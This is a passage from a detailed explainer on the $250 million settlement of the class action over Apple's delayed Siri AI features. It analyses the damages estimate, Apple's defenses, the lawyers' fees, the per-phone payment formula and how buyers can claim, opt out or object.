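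Apple would have had trouble dismissing conjoint surveys entirely, because it had used them itself in its patent fight with Samsung. In a declaration in *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd. et al*, its expert, Hauser, defended his surveys against three experts hired by Samsung. Greenbook's *How Apple, Samsung and Conjoint Came Together* praised him for apparently testing only seven features, since people pay less attention as the choices get harder. It also noted that such surveys don't need huge samples. Apple could still have criticized the design of Gaskin's survey.

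One likely objection was that what people would pay for a feature does not establish what Apple would charge. Without the Siri claims, Apple might have kept its prices the same and sold fewer phones. In that case, people who would have bought one anyway paid no premium for the feature, however much they wanted it. Clarkson Law Firm writes that Gaskin designed the survey to estimate a market price premium, but the motion does not explain how he accounted for Apple's pricing decisions.

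### Apple's defenses

Apple set out most of its defenses in its September 2025 motion to dismiss. Some of them could have defeated the lawsuit without changing the estimate of what buyers lost.

One was that Apple had said from the start that the features would arrive over time. If a court had found this warning clear enough, the buyers would have lost and the 5.5% would not have mattered. A court might instead have found that buyers should have expected a wait, but not one of two years. Their loss would then have been smaller, because it would have covered only the unexpected part of the delay.

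Apple also stressed how many other features it had delivered. It added that the plaintiffs were still using phones they didn't claim were defective, according to its motion as quoted in iDrop News' *Apple Pushes Back Against ‘Baseless’ Siri Lawsuit*. But the number of features is a poor guide to their value. In March 2025, Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* called the delivered ones "nice-to-have" and said the delayed ones had generated the most excitement at the 2024 demonstration. The estimate also attributes 94.5% of the price to everything else in the phone, so it already assumes that buyers got most of what they paid for.

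Apple's lawyers argued that people buy iPhones for many reasons, including better cameras, faster chips and improved displays, MacRumors reported. A conjoint survey partly answers this argument because it is meant to separate the value of one feature from the rest. Someone who bought the phone mainly for its camera could still have paid extra because of Siri.

The argument was a bigger threat to the buyers' case on reliance, meaning whether buyers acted on what Apple told them. According to iDrop News, Apple complained that many plaintiffs only "remember seeing" advertisements, without identifying a particular one. If a judge had required each buyer to prove which advertisement they saw and how it affected them, the case might have been impossible to run as a class action.

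### Does late delivery erase the loss?

The biggest threat to the buyers' damages was Apple's argument that their losses would disappear once it delivered the features in a free update. *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard* gave that argument some support.

Robert Waller bought an HP backup drive called SimpleSave. According to Midpage's *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard Co*, he complained that HP advertised the drive as an "automatic, hands-free backup", but users had to program it to save some types of file. After he sued, HP released a free software update that fixed the problem. In 2013 Judge Larry Burns refused to certify a class, reasoning that buyers who had the update "now have just what they paid for".

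Loeb & Loeb overstate the ruling when they say the update "mooted the claim". In *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard Company et al* (2013), Judge Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California denied class certification "without prejudice", so Waller could try again, and scheduled a separate hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial. One federal trial judge's decision does not bind another, so Judge Noël Wise could have disagreed with it. The law was also unsettled. Tushnet's *Software update defeats class certification* (2013) described California's federal trial courts as perhaps "just thrashing around" over how to apply the rule that only injured people can sue in federal court to class actions.

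A good reply to Apple's argument is that a buyer who paid extra in September 2024 for a feature that came in September 2026 went without it for two years, and people who sold their phones in the meantime never got it. But this supports a smaller claim than Gaskin's figure, which compares the value of having the feature with not having it. Clarkson Law Firm concedes that the premium for a late feature "might be smaller".

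As a rough estimate, someone who keeps an iPhone 16 for four years and has the new Siri for only the last two loses half of the $61.06 premium, or about $31. At $31 a phone, the class would have lost about $1.1 billion, and the fund would cover 22% of that. People may value a phone's early years more than its later ones, which would make the loss larger.

The buyers' lawyers signed the deal before Apple had released the features, and they warned the judge that Apple's argument could leave the class with nothing even if the buyers proved that Apple had misled people. Apple has since released the features, so that risk would be greater if the settlement fell through and the buyers returned to court.

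### The other risks of going on

The buyers' lawyers knew of no earlier case about an AI marketing campaign on this scale, and wrote that there were "virtually no appellate court opinions" on AI products. They did not know whether courts would accept that buyers had relied on claims about AI software built into a larger product, or that an expert could isolate the loss. Lawyers asking a judge to approve their settlement have a reason to stress the risks of continuing the case. Still, the judge had not ruled on the motion to dismiss when they settled, so the case could have failed at its first stage.

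Seeking a nationwide class was also risky. The buyers' lawyers wanted to apply California law to purchases in every state because Apple's iOS software license and media services terms had clauses selecting California law. Apple said those clauses did not apply to the buyers' claims. If the judge had agreed with Apple, the lawyers would have had only their state-by-state claims, which had plaintiffs from 38 states. Buyers in the other 12 might have recovered nothing.

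A court can withdraw class certification after granting it. Buyers of computers labeled "Windows Vista Capable" argued that Microsoft's campaign had inflated demand and prices for basic machines, a theory much like the one against Apple. The court certified a class but later reversed that decision in its *Order Decertifying Class*.

The $250 million settlement is about 11% of a $2.26 billion claim, so it is worth as much as a one-in-nine chance of winning the full amount. If buyers had a 50% chance of success at each of three stages (the motion to dismiss, class certification and trial), their chance of passing all three would be 12.5%. The claim would then be worth about $283 million, before counting the cost and years of delay. Nobody knows the real odds, and if they were somewhat better, the settlement would look cheap for Apple. But if getting the features late rather than never halved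 the buyers' loss, the same odds would make the claim worth only about $142 million.

### The argument that it is too little

The day after the lawyers filed the deal, the blogger Michael Tsai wrote that the standard payment of $25 "doesn't seem like much consolation" for anyone who really bought an iPhone costing more than $800 because of the missing features. In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, Tsai (2026) also said he was not sure what would be better, since a refund months later is little use to someone who has already given up their old phone.

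Under the price-premium theory, it is fairer to compare the payment with the overpayment, which would be $44 on an $800 phone. A $25 payment is more than half of that. But Tsai's point holds for people who would not have upgraded at all. One MacRumors reader reported replacing an iPhone 14 with a 16 Pro Max only because of Apple Intelligence. Using an average premium assumes that this reader lost the same amount as someone who bought the same phone for its camera, although the reader may have lost much more.

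Another blogger, Manton Reece, whom Tsai quotes, objected that such cases are now "rarely about the customers" and mostly benefit lawyers. His complaint is about how the money is divided, so a larger settlement would not resolve it. The five plaintiffs who opposed preliminary approval also did not make the total their main criticism, at least in the judge's summary.

Some of Tsai's readers wanted Apple to pay more than it had gained from the advertising, so that other companies wouldn't do the same. The settlement looks small by that standard. At the average price, buyers paid about $41 billion for the eligible devices, and $250 million is 0.6% of that. But most of those sales would probably have happened anyway, and the lawsuit's main measure of damages was how much buyers overpaid.

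### Is 11% normal?

Brian Danitz, one of the lead lawyers for the buyers, called the settlement "one of the largest in a false advertising case" (Berg, 2026, *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*). His firm expects to share in the fees, and the fund is large partly because the class is large.

Clarkson Law Firm's better argument is that courts have approved comparable fractions. It cites a $50 million settlement over faulty MacBook keyboards, which a judge approved in 2023 at about 9% to 28% of the estimated damages. Because that range describes a single settlement, it must reflect different estimates of the damage, from about $180 million to $560 million. The Siri buyers' 11% is measured against a maximum, so the closer comparison is the 9% that keyboard owners got against the highest estimate.

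The keyboard case was further along than the Siri case when it settled. AppleInsider's *Apple's $50M keyboard settlement deemed fair, reasonable by US judge* notes that it began in 2018 and that the court certified the class in 2021, before the deal. The Siri buyers settled without a certified class, so the keyboard buyers should have been able to demand more. The keyboard buyers also waited about five years from the first lawsuit to final approval, and Kroll (2023) records several objections to the settlement.

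The motion also lists four other technology settlements as evidence that 11% is acceptable. It gives no damage estimates for them, so they cannot support that claim. They do allow a cruder comparison, of the fund with the number of class members:

| Case, as listed by Clarkson Law Firm | Fund | Class members | Fund per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smith v. Apple* (cracked Apple Watch screens) | $20 million | 541,552 | $36.93 |
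| *Nexus 6P* (faulty Google and Huawei phones) | $9.75 million | 500,000 | $19.50 |
| *Landsheft v. Apple* (Delayed Siri features) | $250 million | about 36 million | $6.94 |
| *Apple Device Performance* (slowed iPhones) | $310–500 million | 90,119,272 | $3.44–$5.55 |
| *Lopez v. Apple* (Siri recordings) | $95 million | 85 million | $1.12 |

The two cases with much higher amounts involved small classes and hardware that allegedly broke. Among the three very large classes, the Siri buyers had the highest amount. The settlement therefore looks ordinary or somewhat better, though a broken watch, a slow phone and a recorded conversation are different kinds of harm.

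Judge Wise found in July that the deal fell "within the range of possible final approval". She did not mention the 5.5% estimate or the 11% in her order. According to the notice in the *Settlement Agreement* (2026), class members cannot ask for a larger settlement because the court can only approve or reject this one.

### What 11% means for one buyer

The 11% is the whole fund as a share of the total estimated loss, not the share of the overpayment that each claimant gets back. Divided among all eligible phones, the fund would come to $6.74 each, and less after costs. But in cases like this most people never file a claim, which leaves more for those who do.

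A payment of $25 would return about 41% of the average estimated premium. The maximum of $95 would be more than one and a half times the premium, though the judge understood that payments were unlikely to get that high. Apple's keyboard settlement fund likewise covered only a fraction of the total damage to the class, but *US judge rejects challenges to Apple's $50 million keyboard settlement* reports that claimants were due between $50 and $395 each.

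## What comes out of the $250 million before buyers are paid?

Buyers who claim will share about $174 million if the court awards everything their lawyers said in May 2026 they might request. The other $76 million would go to the lawyers, the named plaintiffs and Verita Global, the company administering the settlement. The lawyers' fee would be $70 million of that, so Judge Noël Wise's decision on the fee will affect how much buyers receive far more than the other deductions will.

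The amounts below come from the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* and from the agreement published by Clarkson Law Firm:

| Item | Amount | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $250,000,000 | 100% |
| Lawyers' fees (maximum) | −$70,000,000 | 28% |
| Lawyers' expenses (maximum) | −$600,000 | 0.2% |
| Awards to 65 named plaintiffs (maximum) | −$130,000 | 0.1% |
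| Notice and administration | −$5,444,056 | 2.2% |
| **Net fund for claimants** | **$173,825,944** | **69.5%** |

The final figure will differ slightly because the fund earns interest, which belongs to the class, and Verita must pay any taxes the fund owes. Interest and taxes are unlikely to change the total much before final approval, because Apple initially had to pay in only the $5,444,056 for administration.

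The lawyers filed their fee request in November 2026, and it is available on the settlement website. The court had ordered them to file it at least 35 days before the objection deadline so that buyers could read it in time to oppose it. The table uses the ceilings from May, so the net fund will be larger if the lawyers have asked for less or the judge awards less. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that the lawyers also forecast payments well above the standard $25 in the November motion. That forecast helps them argue that they got a good result, but it depends on few buyers filing claims.

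### Administration, expenses and awards

Verita's $5.4 million, about 15 cents per class member, covers the notices, postage, the website, the telephone line, claims processing and payments. It also covers the work of Covalynt, which screens claims for fraud and updates old contact details. Every false claim that gets through reduces the share paid to honest claimants.

The lawyers chose Verita from three bidders. They disclosed that two of the three lead firms had each used Verita in two other cases in the previous two years.

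The agreement caps Verita's costs at $5,444,056 but allows for overruns. If Verita runs into unexpected costs, it must promptly tell the lawyers for both sides, who can agree in good faith to pay it more out of the $250 million. Apple would owe nothing further, so its lawyers have no direct financial reason to object. Still, a 50% overrun would reduce the net fund by only about 1.6%.

The lawyers' expenses are payments to others, mainly for experts, mediation and document management. By May they had spent $349,012.55. They added an allowance of up to $250,987.45 for future costs, such as travel to hearings and document hosting, for a total of exactly $600,000. The allowance seems to have been chosen to reach a round number, so the actual expenses may be lower.

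The 65 named plaintiffs can each receive up to $2,000 for their work on the case. They hired lawyers, handed over documents, answered questions and agreed to testify if asked. Courts examine these awards because a plaintiff who expects a large one might accept a settlement that is poor for everyone else. The maximum award is 80 times the standard payment for a phone, but refusing them all would add less than half a cent per eligible device.

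### Is 28% a normal fee?

Class members never negotiated a fee with the lawyers, so the judge has to set one. Federal courts in California can set the fee as a percentage of the fund or calculate it from the hours the lawyers worked. Judges often use one method and check the result against the other.

The Ninth Circuit's benchmark for lawyers' fees is 25% of the fund. A judge can award more or less but has to explain why, considering factors such as the result, the lawyers' risk, the quality of their work and awards in similar cases. Here 25% would be $62.5 million, which is $7.5 million below the lawyers' ceiling.

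The May motion also gives the fees in the four technology settlements it uses for comparison:

- 23% in the case over faulty Nexus 6P phones
- 25% in the case over cracked Apple Watch screens
- 26% in the case over slowed iPhones
- 30% in *Lopez*, the case over Siri recordings

A 28% fee falls within this range, although the lawyers chose the examples. The only larger settlement on the list, over slowed iPhones, had a 26% fee. The same rate would give the Siri lawyers $65 million.

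Judges can reduce lawyers' fee requests. In *Grace v. Apple*, a case about FaceTime on older iPhones, the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorneys' Fees, Reimbursement of Expenses* (2020) requested $5.4 million, or 30% of an $18 million fund. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California awarded $5.04 million, or 28%, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Attorneys' Fees*.

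*Grace* gives the Siri lawyers a precedent for 28%, but its fund was about one-fourteenth the size. The Ninth Circuit warned in its 2011 *Bluetooth Headset* decision that when a fund is huge, even 25% might be a windfall for the hours the lawyers worked. If so, the judge should lower the percentage or base the fee on the hours instead.

### What the hours show

To check a percentage fee, a judge multiplies the lawyers' hours by their normal hourly rates to get a figure called the lodestar. Dividing the proposed fee by the lodestar gives a multiplier, which shows how many times their normal rates the lawyers would earn.

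By May, the buyers' lawyers had recorded 12,723.69 hours, worth $11,912,039.50 at their rates, or about $936 an hour on average. A $70 million fee would be about 5.9 times that $11.9 million, or roughly $5,500 an hour.

A multiplier of 5.9 is high compared with the one in *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (2002), the Ninth Circuit's best-known decision on such fees. The court upheld a 28% fee, which helps the Siri lawyers, but the multiplier was only 3.65. The court also surveyed fees in other large settlements and found that most multipliers were between 1 and 4, though a few were much higher. Multipliers have no fixed limit, so Judge Wise could approve 5.9 if she thought the result and the risk justified it.

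The table shows how different fees would affect the net fund, with the other deductions unchanged and the hours as they stood in May:

| Fee | Share of the fund | Multiplier | Net fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 28% | 5.9 | $173.8 million |
| $62.5 million | 25% | 5.2 | $181.3 million |
| $50 million | 20% | 4.2 | $193.8 million |
| $43.5 million | 17.4% | 3.65 | $200.3 million |

Even the 25% benchmark produces a multiplier above 5, so the size of the fund is a bigger issue than the extra three percentage points.

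The multipliers will fall as the lawyers add the hours they have worked since May, including time spent on the preliminary approval hearing and the response to the five plaintiffs who opposed approval. But for a $70 million fee to equal four times the lodestar, they would need about 6,000 more hours at the same average rate, which would increase their total by nearly half after they had signed the settlement.

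In May the lawyers promised to support the fee request with a "fully audited" account of their time. They said all the firms had submitted their hours for approval every month and the three lead firms had done about 93% of the work. The lead firms will decide how to divide the fee. The agreement lists eight firms as counsel for the plaintiffs, including Pomerantz, which represented the five who opposed the deal.

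### Do the lawyers gain too much?

Manton Reece, the blogger quoted by Tsai, described class actions against technology companies as "lawyers skimming some of the money". He guessed that the lawyers' fee would be 25%, or $62.5 million, which is below the ceiling on that fee.

Buyers as a group would receive about $2.50 for every dollar the lawyers got. But a single firm could receive tens of millions of dollars, while a buyer with one phone might get $25. The case combined millions of claims too small for anyone to bring alone, so that gap doesn't by itself make the fee unfair. It is harder to judge whether the lawyers needed this much to take the case.

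The lawyers justify their fee mainly by the risk of not being paid. Their fee comes out of the settlement, so they would have had no fund to draw on if Apple had won, and the motion to dismiss was still undecided when they reached the deal. A firm that wins only one of six equally demanding cases needs about six times its normal rates in that case to cover its work on all six. A multiplier of 5.9 therefore makes sense if the lawyers had only about a 17% chance of being paid.

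The lawyers' odds were probably better than that, because they could earn a fee without winning at trial. Apple could settle at any stage, as companies facing a claim of this size often do. The lawyers reached an agreement in principle only nine months after the first lawsuit, which limited the time and money they had at stake. Their expenses are capped at $600,000, well below the $1,083,045 awarded in *Grace*, a case filed in 2017 that was still in court in late 2020.

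The lawyers also say that the case needed an unusual amount of early work. They vetted hundreds of potential plaintiffs, wrote a complaint with more than 1,100 paragraphs, commissioned consumer surveys and hired investigators to look for whistleblowers. This work helps explain how they obtained $250 million before a class was certified. However, the lodestar should already include those hours, so the work is a weaker reason for a high multiplier than the risk.

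A better argument for a percentage fee is that it rewards lawyers for the result. If courts paid only for hours, lawyers would have a reason to drag cases out. Three more years of litigation for the same $250 million would have lowered the multiplier and left buyers worse off. But the size of this fund also depends on how many iPhones Apple sold. A case covering 37 million phones does not take ten times as much legal work as one covering 3.7 million, even if it settles for ten times as much.

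The risk and the quick result justify paying the lawyers well above their normal rates. Paying them nearly six times those rates, as the May figures imply, is harder to justify, and a fee below the 25% benchmark would still be generous.

### Who can challenge the fee, and where a reduction goes

Apple has not agreed to any particular fee and kept the right to oppose both the lawyers' request and the awards to the named plaintiffs. It has little financial reason to oppose them, because it pays $250 million either way. The main checks on these amounts are therefore the judge and any class members who object.

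The US District Court for the Northern District of California will consider the fee separately from the settlement, so Judge Wise can approve the deal and still cut the fee, and the agreement would remain binding. Each percentage point cut from the fee adds $2.5 million, or about 1.4%, to the net fund available for claimants.

Following Judge Wise's standing order, the lawyers said they would ask her to hold back 10% of their fee until they have filed a final accounting of how the money was distributed. On a $70 million fee, that is $7 million. The hold-back doesn't reduce the fee, but it gives the lawyers a reason to make sure buyers get paid. Any interest earned on the money in the meantime goes to the class.

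## How much will each claimant receive per phone?

Claimants will probably receive between $61 and $95 per phone, if the November 2026 forecast by the buyers' lawyers holds. The amount depends mainly on how many phones people claim for by 21 December. The $25 in the settlement agreement is a starting figure, and payments could be higher or lower.

### The formula

The rule comes down to one division and a ceiling:

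> Payment per phone = net fund ÷ number of phones with a valid claim, up to $95

The net fund is what remains after fees, awards and costs. It would be about $173.8 million if the court grants the maximum amounts the lawyers named in May.

The agreement published by Clarkson Law Firm reaches the same result in more steps. It sets a "presumptive payment" of $25 per phone. All payments are then adjusted proportionally, down if the valid claims total more than the net fund at that rate, or up to a maximum of $95 per phone if they total less.

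If people make valid claims for 10 million phones, the claims come to $250 million at $25 each. The net fund covers only 69.5% of that, so each payment falls to $17.38. If they make valid claims for 2 million phones, the claims come to $50 million. The net fund is almost three and a half times that amount, so each payment rises to $86.91.

The $25 cancels out in both examples, so claimants would receive the same amounts if the agreement had started from $10 or $50. The figure gives buyers a rough idea of what to expect. Open Class Actions' *Apple Intelligence $250M Settlement* wrongly describes it as a "floor" for payments, since the agreement sets a maximum but no minimum.

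With a net fund of $173.8 million, the payments work out as follows:

| Phones with a valid claim | Share of eligible devices | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.83 million | Up to 4.9% | $95.00 |
| 2.85 million | 7.7% | $61.06 |
| 3.71 million | 10% | $46.88 |
| 6.95 million | 18.8% | $25.00 |
| 18.54 million | 50% | $9.38 |
| 37.08 million | 100% | $4.69 |

Below the cap, doubling the number of claims halves the payment per phone. The payment falls below $25 only if people claim for nearly one in five eligible phones.

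TidBITS's *Apple Settles “More Personalized” Siri Delay Lawsuit for $250 Million* (2026), published in May, gives nearly the same thresholds. According to Lake, the newsletter calculated that about 7 million claims, or 19% of eligible devices, would reduce the payment to $25, and about 1.8 million would allow the full $95. The small differences from the table come from rounding.

### What happened in earlier cases

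The lawyers' May motion did not estimate how many buyers would claim. Instead, Clarkson Law Firm pointed the judge to the claim rates in four earlier technology settlements. The next table applies those rates to the 37,078,131 eligible devices:

| Earlier case | Claim rate | Phones claimed at that rate | Payment without a cap | Actual payment | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lopez v. Apple* (Siri recordings) | 2.57% | 0.95 million | $182.42 | $95.00 | $83.3 million |
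| *Smith v. Apple* (cracked Apple Watch screens) | 3.35% | 1.24 million | $139.94 | $95.00 | $55.8 million |
| *Apple Device Performance* (slowed iPhones) | 3.6% | 1.33 million | $130.22 | $95.00 | $47.0 million |
| *Nexus 6P* (faulty Google and Huawei phones) | 18% | 6.67 million | $26.04 | $26.04 | None |

Payments would reach the cap at three of the four rates, with tens of millions of dollars left over. The exception, *Nexus 6P*, is probably the least useful guide because its class had only 500,000 members, and owners who could prove a defect could get up to $325 per phone, a much stronger incentive to file a claim than $25.

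The other three rates also need some caution, because the lawyers' chart lists them beside the number of class members, but one person can claim for several devices. This can matter a lot, as in *Lopez*, where the chart gives a payment of $20 per device but Open Class Actions puts the actual payment at about $8, after about 2.19 million claims. The website is not a strong source, but its claim count fits the lawyers' figures, since 2.57% of 85 million class members is 2.18 million.

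*Lopez* claimants could list up to five devices each, Fortune (2025) reported. After the $28.5 million fee in the lawyers' chart, the $95 million fund had $66.5 million left for claimants and other costs, or about $30 per claim. At about $8 per device, the average claim would have covered between three and four devices. A small share of eligible people therefore claimed for a large number of devices, and the payment per device fell well short of $20.

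The same thing is unlikely to happen on that scale here, because the class has only about 103 eligible phones for every 100 members. If 3.6% of the 36 million members claim, payments would drop below $95 only when claimants average more than 1.4 phones each. That is possible if families and companies with many phones are more likely to file than people with one.

The *Smith* figures are inconsistent. A 3.35% claim rate among 541,552 members is about 18,000 claims. At the chart's $20 per device, one device per claim would have used less than $400,000 of a $20 million fund. The lawyers may have taken the rate and the number of members from different groups of watch owners, but the motion does not explain the discrepancy.

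In the case over slowed iPhones, the chart lists $25 per device, the same starting figure as in the Siri settlement. But a 3.6% claim rate among 90 million members means about 3.2 million claims, and the fund was at least $310 million, with an $80.6 million fee. If the rest went to claimants, they got about $70 per claim before other costs. The chart therefore seems to list the amounts the settlements advertised, and actual payments can be higher or lower.

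### Why the judge expected payments below the cap

In her July order, Judge Wise wrote that payments had a "low probability" of reaching the cap. Both sides had told her this at the hearing on 8 July, citing the "robust" plan for notifying buyers as the reason.

The payment per phone will fall below the cap only if valid claims cover more than 4.9% of eligible phones. That is almost twice the rate in *Lopez* and well above the 3.6% in the case over slowed iPhones.

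The lawyers had some reason to expect more claims. Apple gave Verita contact details for most buyers, so Verita could write to them directly instead of relying on advertisements. The plan called for a partly pre-filled claim form and, where needed, at least two reminder emails. Claimants can also choose a digital payment through services such as PayPal or Venmo.

But people often ignore such notices, and predictions of the claim rate can be too high. In *Lopez*, court papers forecast that 3% to 5% of eligible consumers would claim, according to Fortune. The actual rate was 2.57%, according to the lawyers' chart.

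### The November forecast

By November, the lawyers were more optimistic about payments. They wrote in their fee request that early participation suggested claimants would probably receive the full $61.06 per phone, "if not more", Lake reports. On 21 November, MacRumors (2026) reported the forecast as at least $61 per eligible iPhone, based on participation so far.

The forecast payment of $61.06 is also the average amount that the lawyers' experts say buyers overpaid. It is very unlikely that the claims data alone produced exactly that sum. More likely, the lawyers had a range of possible payments and chose this figure because it lets them tell the judge that claimants will recover their whole estimated loss. The forecast is best read as a lower limit, and the actual payment will probably be higher.

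Lake's article, published on 7 December, does not include a claim count. The lawyers' forecast of at least $61.06 per phone requires valid claims for no more than about 2.85 million phones, or 7.7% of those eligible. A 7.7% claim rate would be about three times the rate in *Lopez*, so the forecast is compatible with the notice plan having worked fairly well. It is also compatible with far fewer claims and payments at the cap.

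The forecast is better evidence than the rates in the earlier cases because it draws on claims in this settlement. But the lawyers made it about five weeks before the deadline. A high figure would also help the fee request in which they made it, although the judge will see the final count before deciding the fee.

Verita must report the claims to the lawyers on both sides by 31 December, ten days after the deadline. The report will list the claims Verita considers valid and its reasons for rejecting the others. The public may not see these results until the lawyers file their motion for final approval, which is due 35 days before the hearing.

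### What could still change the amount

A late rush of claims is the main thing that could make the forecast too high. Reminder emails and news coverage can prompt people who put off filing, and so may the forecast itself. Someone who didn't bother to claim $25 may file for $61, especially if their family has several phones. Business claims are also hard to predict because one company can claim for many phones.

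The forecast allows for some increase in valid claims. If they came in 20% above 2.85 million, the payment would be $50.88. If they doubled, it would be $30.53. Payments would fall to $25 if valid claims reached about 2.4 times that level. Claims filed after 21 December will not count unless the judge extends the deadline, which her order allows her to do for good cause.

Rejecting a claim leaves more money for the remaining phones. Verita must reject claims that are duplicate or fraudulent, come from people outside the class, or do not materially follow the instructions. It consults the buyers' lawyers about flawed claims that the claimant could correct, so a missing detail does not necessarily mean rejection.

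If people filed claims for 2.85 million phones and Verita rejected a tenth of them, the payment per phone would rise from $61.06 to $67.84. The forecast may already include that increase, because Lake does not specify whether the lawyers counted every claim filed or only those they expected Verita to approve.

The fee award matters less. With valid claims for 2.85 million phones, cutting the lawyers' fee from $70 million to $62.5 million would add $2.63 to each payment, for a total of $63.69. A fee of $50 million would bring the payment to $68.09. If payments have already reached $95, a lower fee only increases the amount left over.

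### What happens to leftover money

If valid claims cover fewer than 1.83 million phones, the fund will have money left after paying $95 per phone. None of it can go back to Apple. Under the agreement, the two sides will discuss what to do with it, and class members have priority. The money goes to a third party only if paying them is "not practical."

The agreement does not rule out a further payment to claimants who have already received $95, so that cap may not be final. In the May motion, the lawyers said the parties would try to distribute the whole fund to class members who file valid claims. Sending the leftover money to buyers who never claimed would be much harder. At the 3.6% claim rate, $47 million would be left over, or about $1.30 for each of the 36 million class members before the cost of sending it.

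Judge Wise's order requires the parties to tell her before any payments go out if a class member would receive more than $95. She almost certainly meant more than $95 for one phone, because the order goes on to refer to the "per-device cap", but read literally it could also cover anyone who claims for two phones at $61 each. The order gives her a chance to review payments above $95 but doesn't forbid them.

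She would have to decide whether the money should go to the claimants or to an outside organization. If the parties gave the claimants the whole $47 million, they would receive $130.22 per phone, more than twice the average overpayment that the buyers' own experts estimated. But giving it to an outside organization would not directly compensate anyone in the class it belongs to, most of whom would have received nothing.

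Giving leftover money to a third party is called cy pres (legal French for "as near as possible"). The recipient is usually a charity or research group whose work should benefit people like the class members. Apple and the buyers' lawyers must agree on a recipient, and the judge must approve it. If they cannot agree, each side submits its own proposal when the court considers final approval. Neither the agreement nor the July order names a candidate.

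The judge would also look at how closely the recipient's work relates to the lawsuit. In *Dennis v. Kellogg* (2012), the Ninth Circuit threw out a settlement over cereal advertising partly because it sent food to charities for the poor. The court accepted that feeding the poor was a good cause but found that it had little to do with false advertising. By that standard, a group that fights misleading advertising would be a safer choice here than a general charity.

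A large remainder would also make the lawyers' fee harder to defend. At the *Lopez* claim rate, buyers would receive $90.5 million and the lawyers up to $70 million, with $83.3 million left over. The lawyers calculate their percentage from the whole $250 million, so their fee would not automatically shrink if fewer people filed claims.

Some money may also be left over from uncashed checks. A check expires after 120 days, and the claimant then has 30 days to ask for a new one before losing the payment. The agreement doesn't specify who gets this money. Its instructions on leftover funds cover only what remains once payments reach the cap, so the parties may need the judge to approve a plan for distributing the money from uncashed checks.

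## How does a buyer claim, opt out or object, and what happens to one who does nothing?

Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim, leave the class or object to the settlement. Those who do nothing get no money, and once the settlement becomes final they can no longer sue Apple over the Delayed Siri features.

| Choice | Deadline | Steps | Money | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 21 December 2026, online or by postmark | Send Verita a claim for each phone | The payment per phone, if the settlement becomes final | Gives up the right to sue Apple over the delay |
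| Opt out | 21 December 2026, by email or postmark | Send Verita a signed request | None | Keeps the right to sue Apple, but cannot object |
| Object | 21 December 2026, by electronic filing or postmark | Send the court a signed statement of reasons | The payment per phone, but only with a separate claim | Can ask to speak at the hearing, but gives up the right to sue if the settlement becomes final |
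| Do nothing | None | None | None | Gives up the right to sue Apple over the delay |

A buyer can both claim and object, but a buyer who opts out can do neither. If someone sends both a claim and an opt-out request, the opt-out counts, though the agreement published by Clarkson Law Firm lets that person withdraw it.

The great majority of buyers will probably do nothing. Even if claims reach the highest level consistent with the lawyers' November forecast, buyers will file no claim for more than nine in ten eligible phones.

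### How buyers hear about the settlement

Apple gives its list of buyers to Verita but not to the buyers' lawyers, and Verita may use it only for the settlement. Verita checks the list for outdated contact details, then emails everyone it can. It finishes the first round of emails within about three weeks and sends at least two reminders.

Verita sends postcards to buyers if it has their postal address but no email address. It can send them in phases, starting with the people most likely to receive them, and stop if more postcards would bring in few extra claims. The plan also includes online advertisements, notices in publications and a press release.

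Notices went out later than the court first planned. The July order gave Verita 45 days, until 31 August, to begin sending them. On 28 August, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Settlement* (2026) reported that Apple's lawyers had proposed starting on 21 September and closing claims on Monday 21 December. *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95 from Apple's AI* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the claims website opened on the morning of 21 September. Buyers were supposed to have 90 days to claim, but the 90th day is a Sunday, which probably explains the Monday deadline.

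Each email contains a claim ID and a PIN, which identify the recipient on the website. Buyers who have not received a notice can still file by entering their phone's serial number, AARP says.

AARP also warns that some settlement notices are scams. The genuine claim form does not require a fee or an Apple password, so a message requesting either is suspect. A buyer who doubts an email can call Verita at 888-988-8945 instead of clicking the link.

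### How to file a claim

The official website is called Smartphone AI Settlement. Buyers can also ask Verita for a paper form, which it will send with a stamped return envelope where that is "economically feasible". The steps are much the same either way:

1. The claimant gives a name, postal address, email address and telephone number.
2. The claimant identifies the phone by its serial number. This appears on the phone under Settings, General and About, and also on the original box or receipt.
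3. The claimant chooses how to receive the money. The options are PayPal, Venmo, an electronic transfer or a check.
4. The claimant confirms the purchase, signs a statement about Siri and submits the form.

An individual repeats this for each phone, while a business can attach a list. Only people who claim online can get a digital payment, so anyone who sends in the paper form will get a check.

CBS News' *Apple settlement offers eligible iPhone owners up to $95* says claimants must enter a serial number. The paper form also accepts the email address of the buyer's Apple Account together with the iPhone's phone number, which helps people who no longer have the phone or its box. The postcard includes a small claim form, but the draft attached to the agreement has space only for a serial number, so someone without one should use the full form.

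Two news guides mention conditions that are not on the claim form. Scribner says only a phone's original purchaser can claim, and Lake describes eligible buyers as people who "did not resell" the phone. Both seem to misread the rule against buying for resale, and a buyer who later sold a used phone should not give up on a claim because of these articles.

Claimants must file "personally". The agreement does not explain this requirement, but it seems aimed at companies that file claims in bulk for other people.

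### The statement about Siri

Every claimant must certify that, at the time of purchase, they "expected to receive a Siri Apple Intelligence ...". Claimants do not have to state on the form which advertisement they saw or provide evidence of what they expected. Verita could hardly check their expectations, so it relies almost entirely on their honesty.

The form does not define "a Siri Apple Intelligence feature". Because the lawsuit is about the more personalized Siri, the phrase most naturally means the delayed functions. A buyer who expected only the smaller improvements, such as typing to Siri, received them within months and has no good basis for signing the form.

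It is less clear whether people who now have the new Siri can sign the statement. Apple released Siri AI on 14 September, a week before claims opened, and many claimants will have installed it on the phone they are claiming for. They can probably still sign if the feature was missing when they bought the phone. Apple and the buyers' lawyers wrote the statement in May, in an agreement that also recorded that Apple expected to deliver more Siri features in free updates, so they are unlikely to have meant that installing such an update would disqualify a buyer.

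On the claim form, claimants certify that their information is true "to the best of my knowledge and belief". Unless the court orders it, the agreement does not require them to sign "under penalty of perjury", which would make a deliberate lie a crime in itself.

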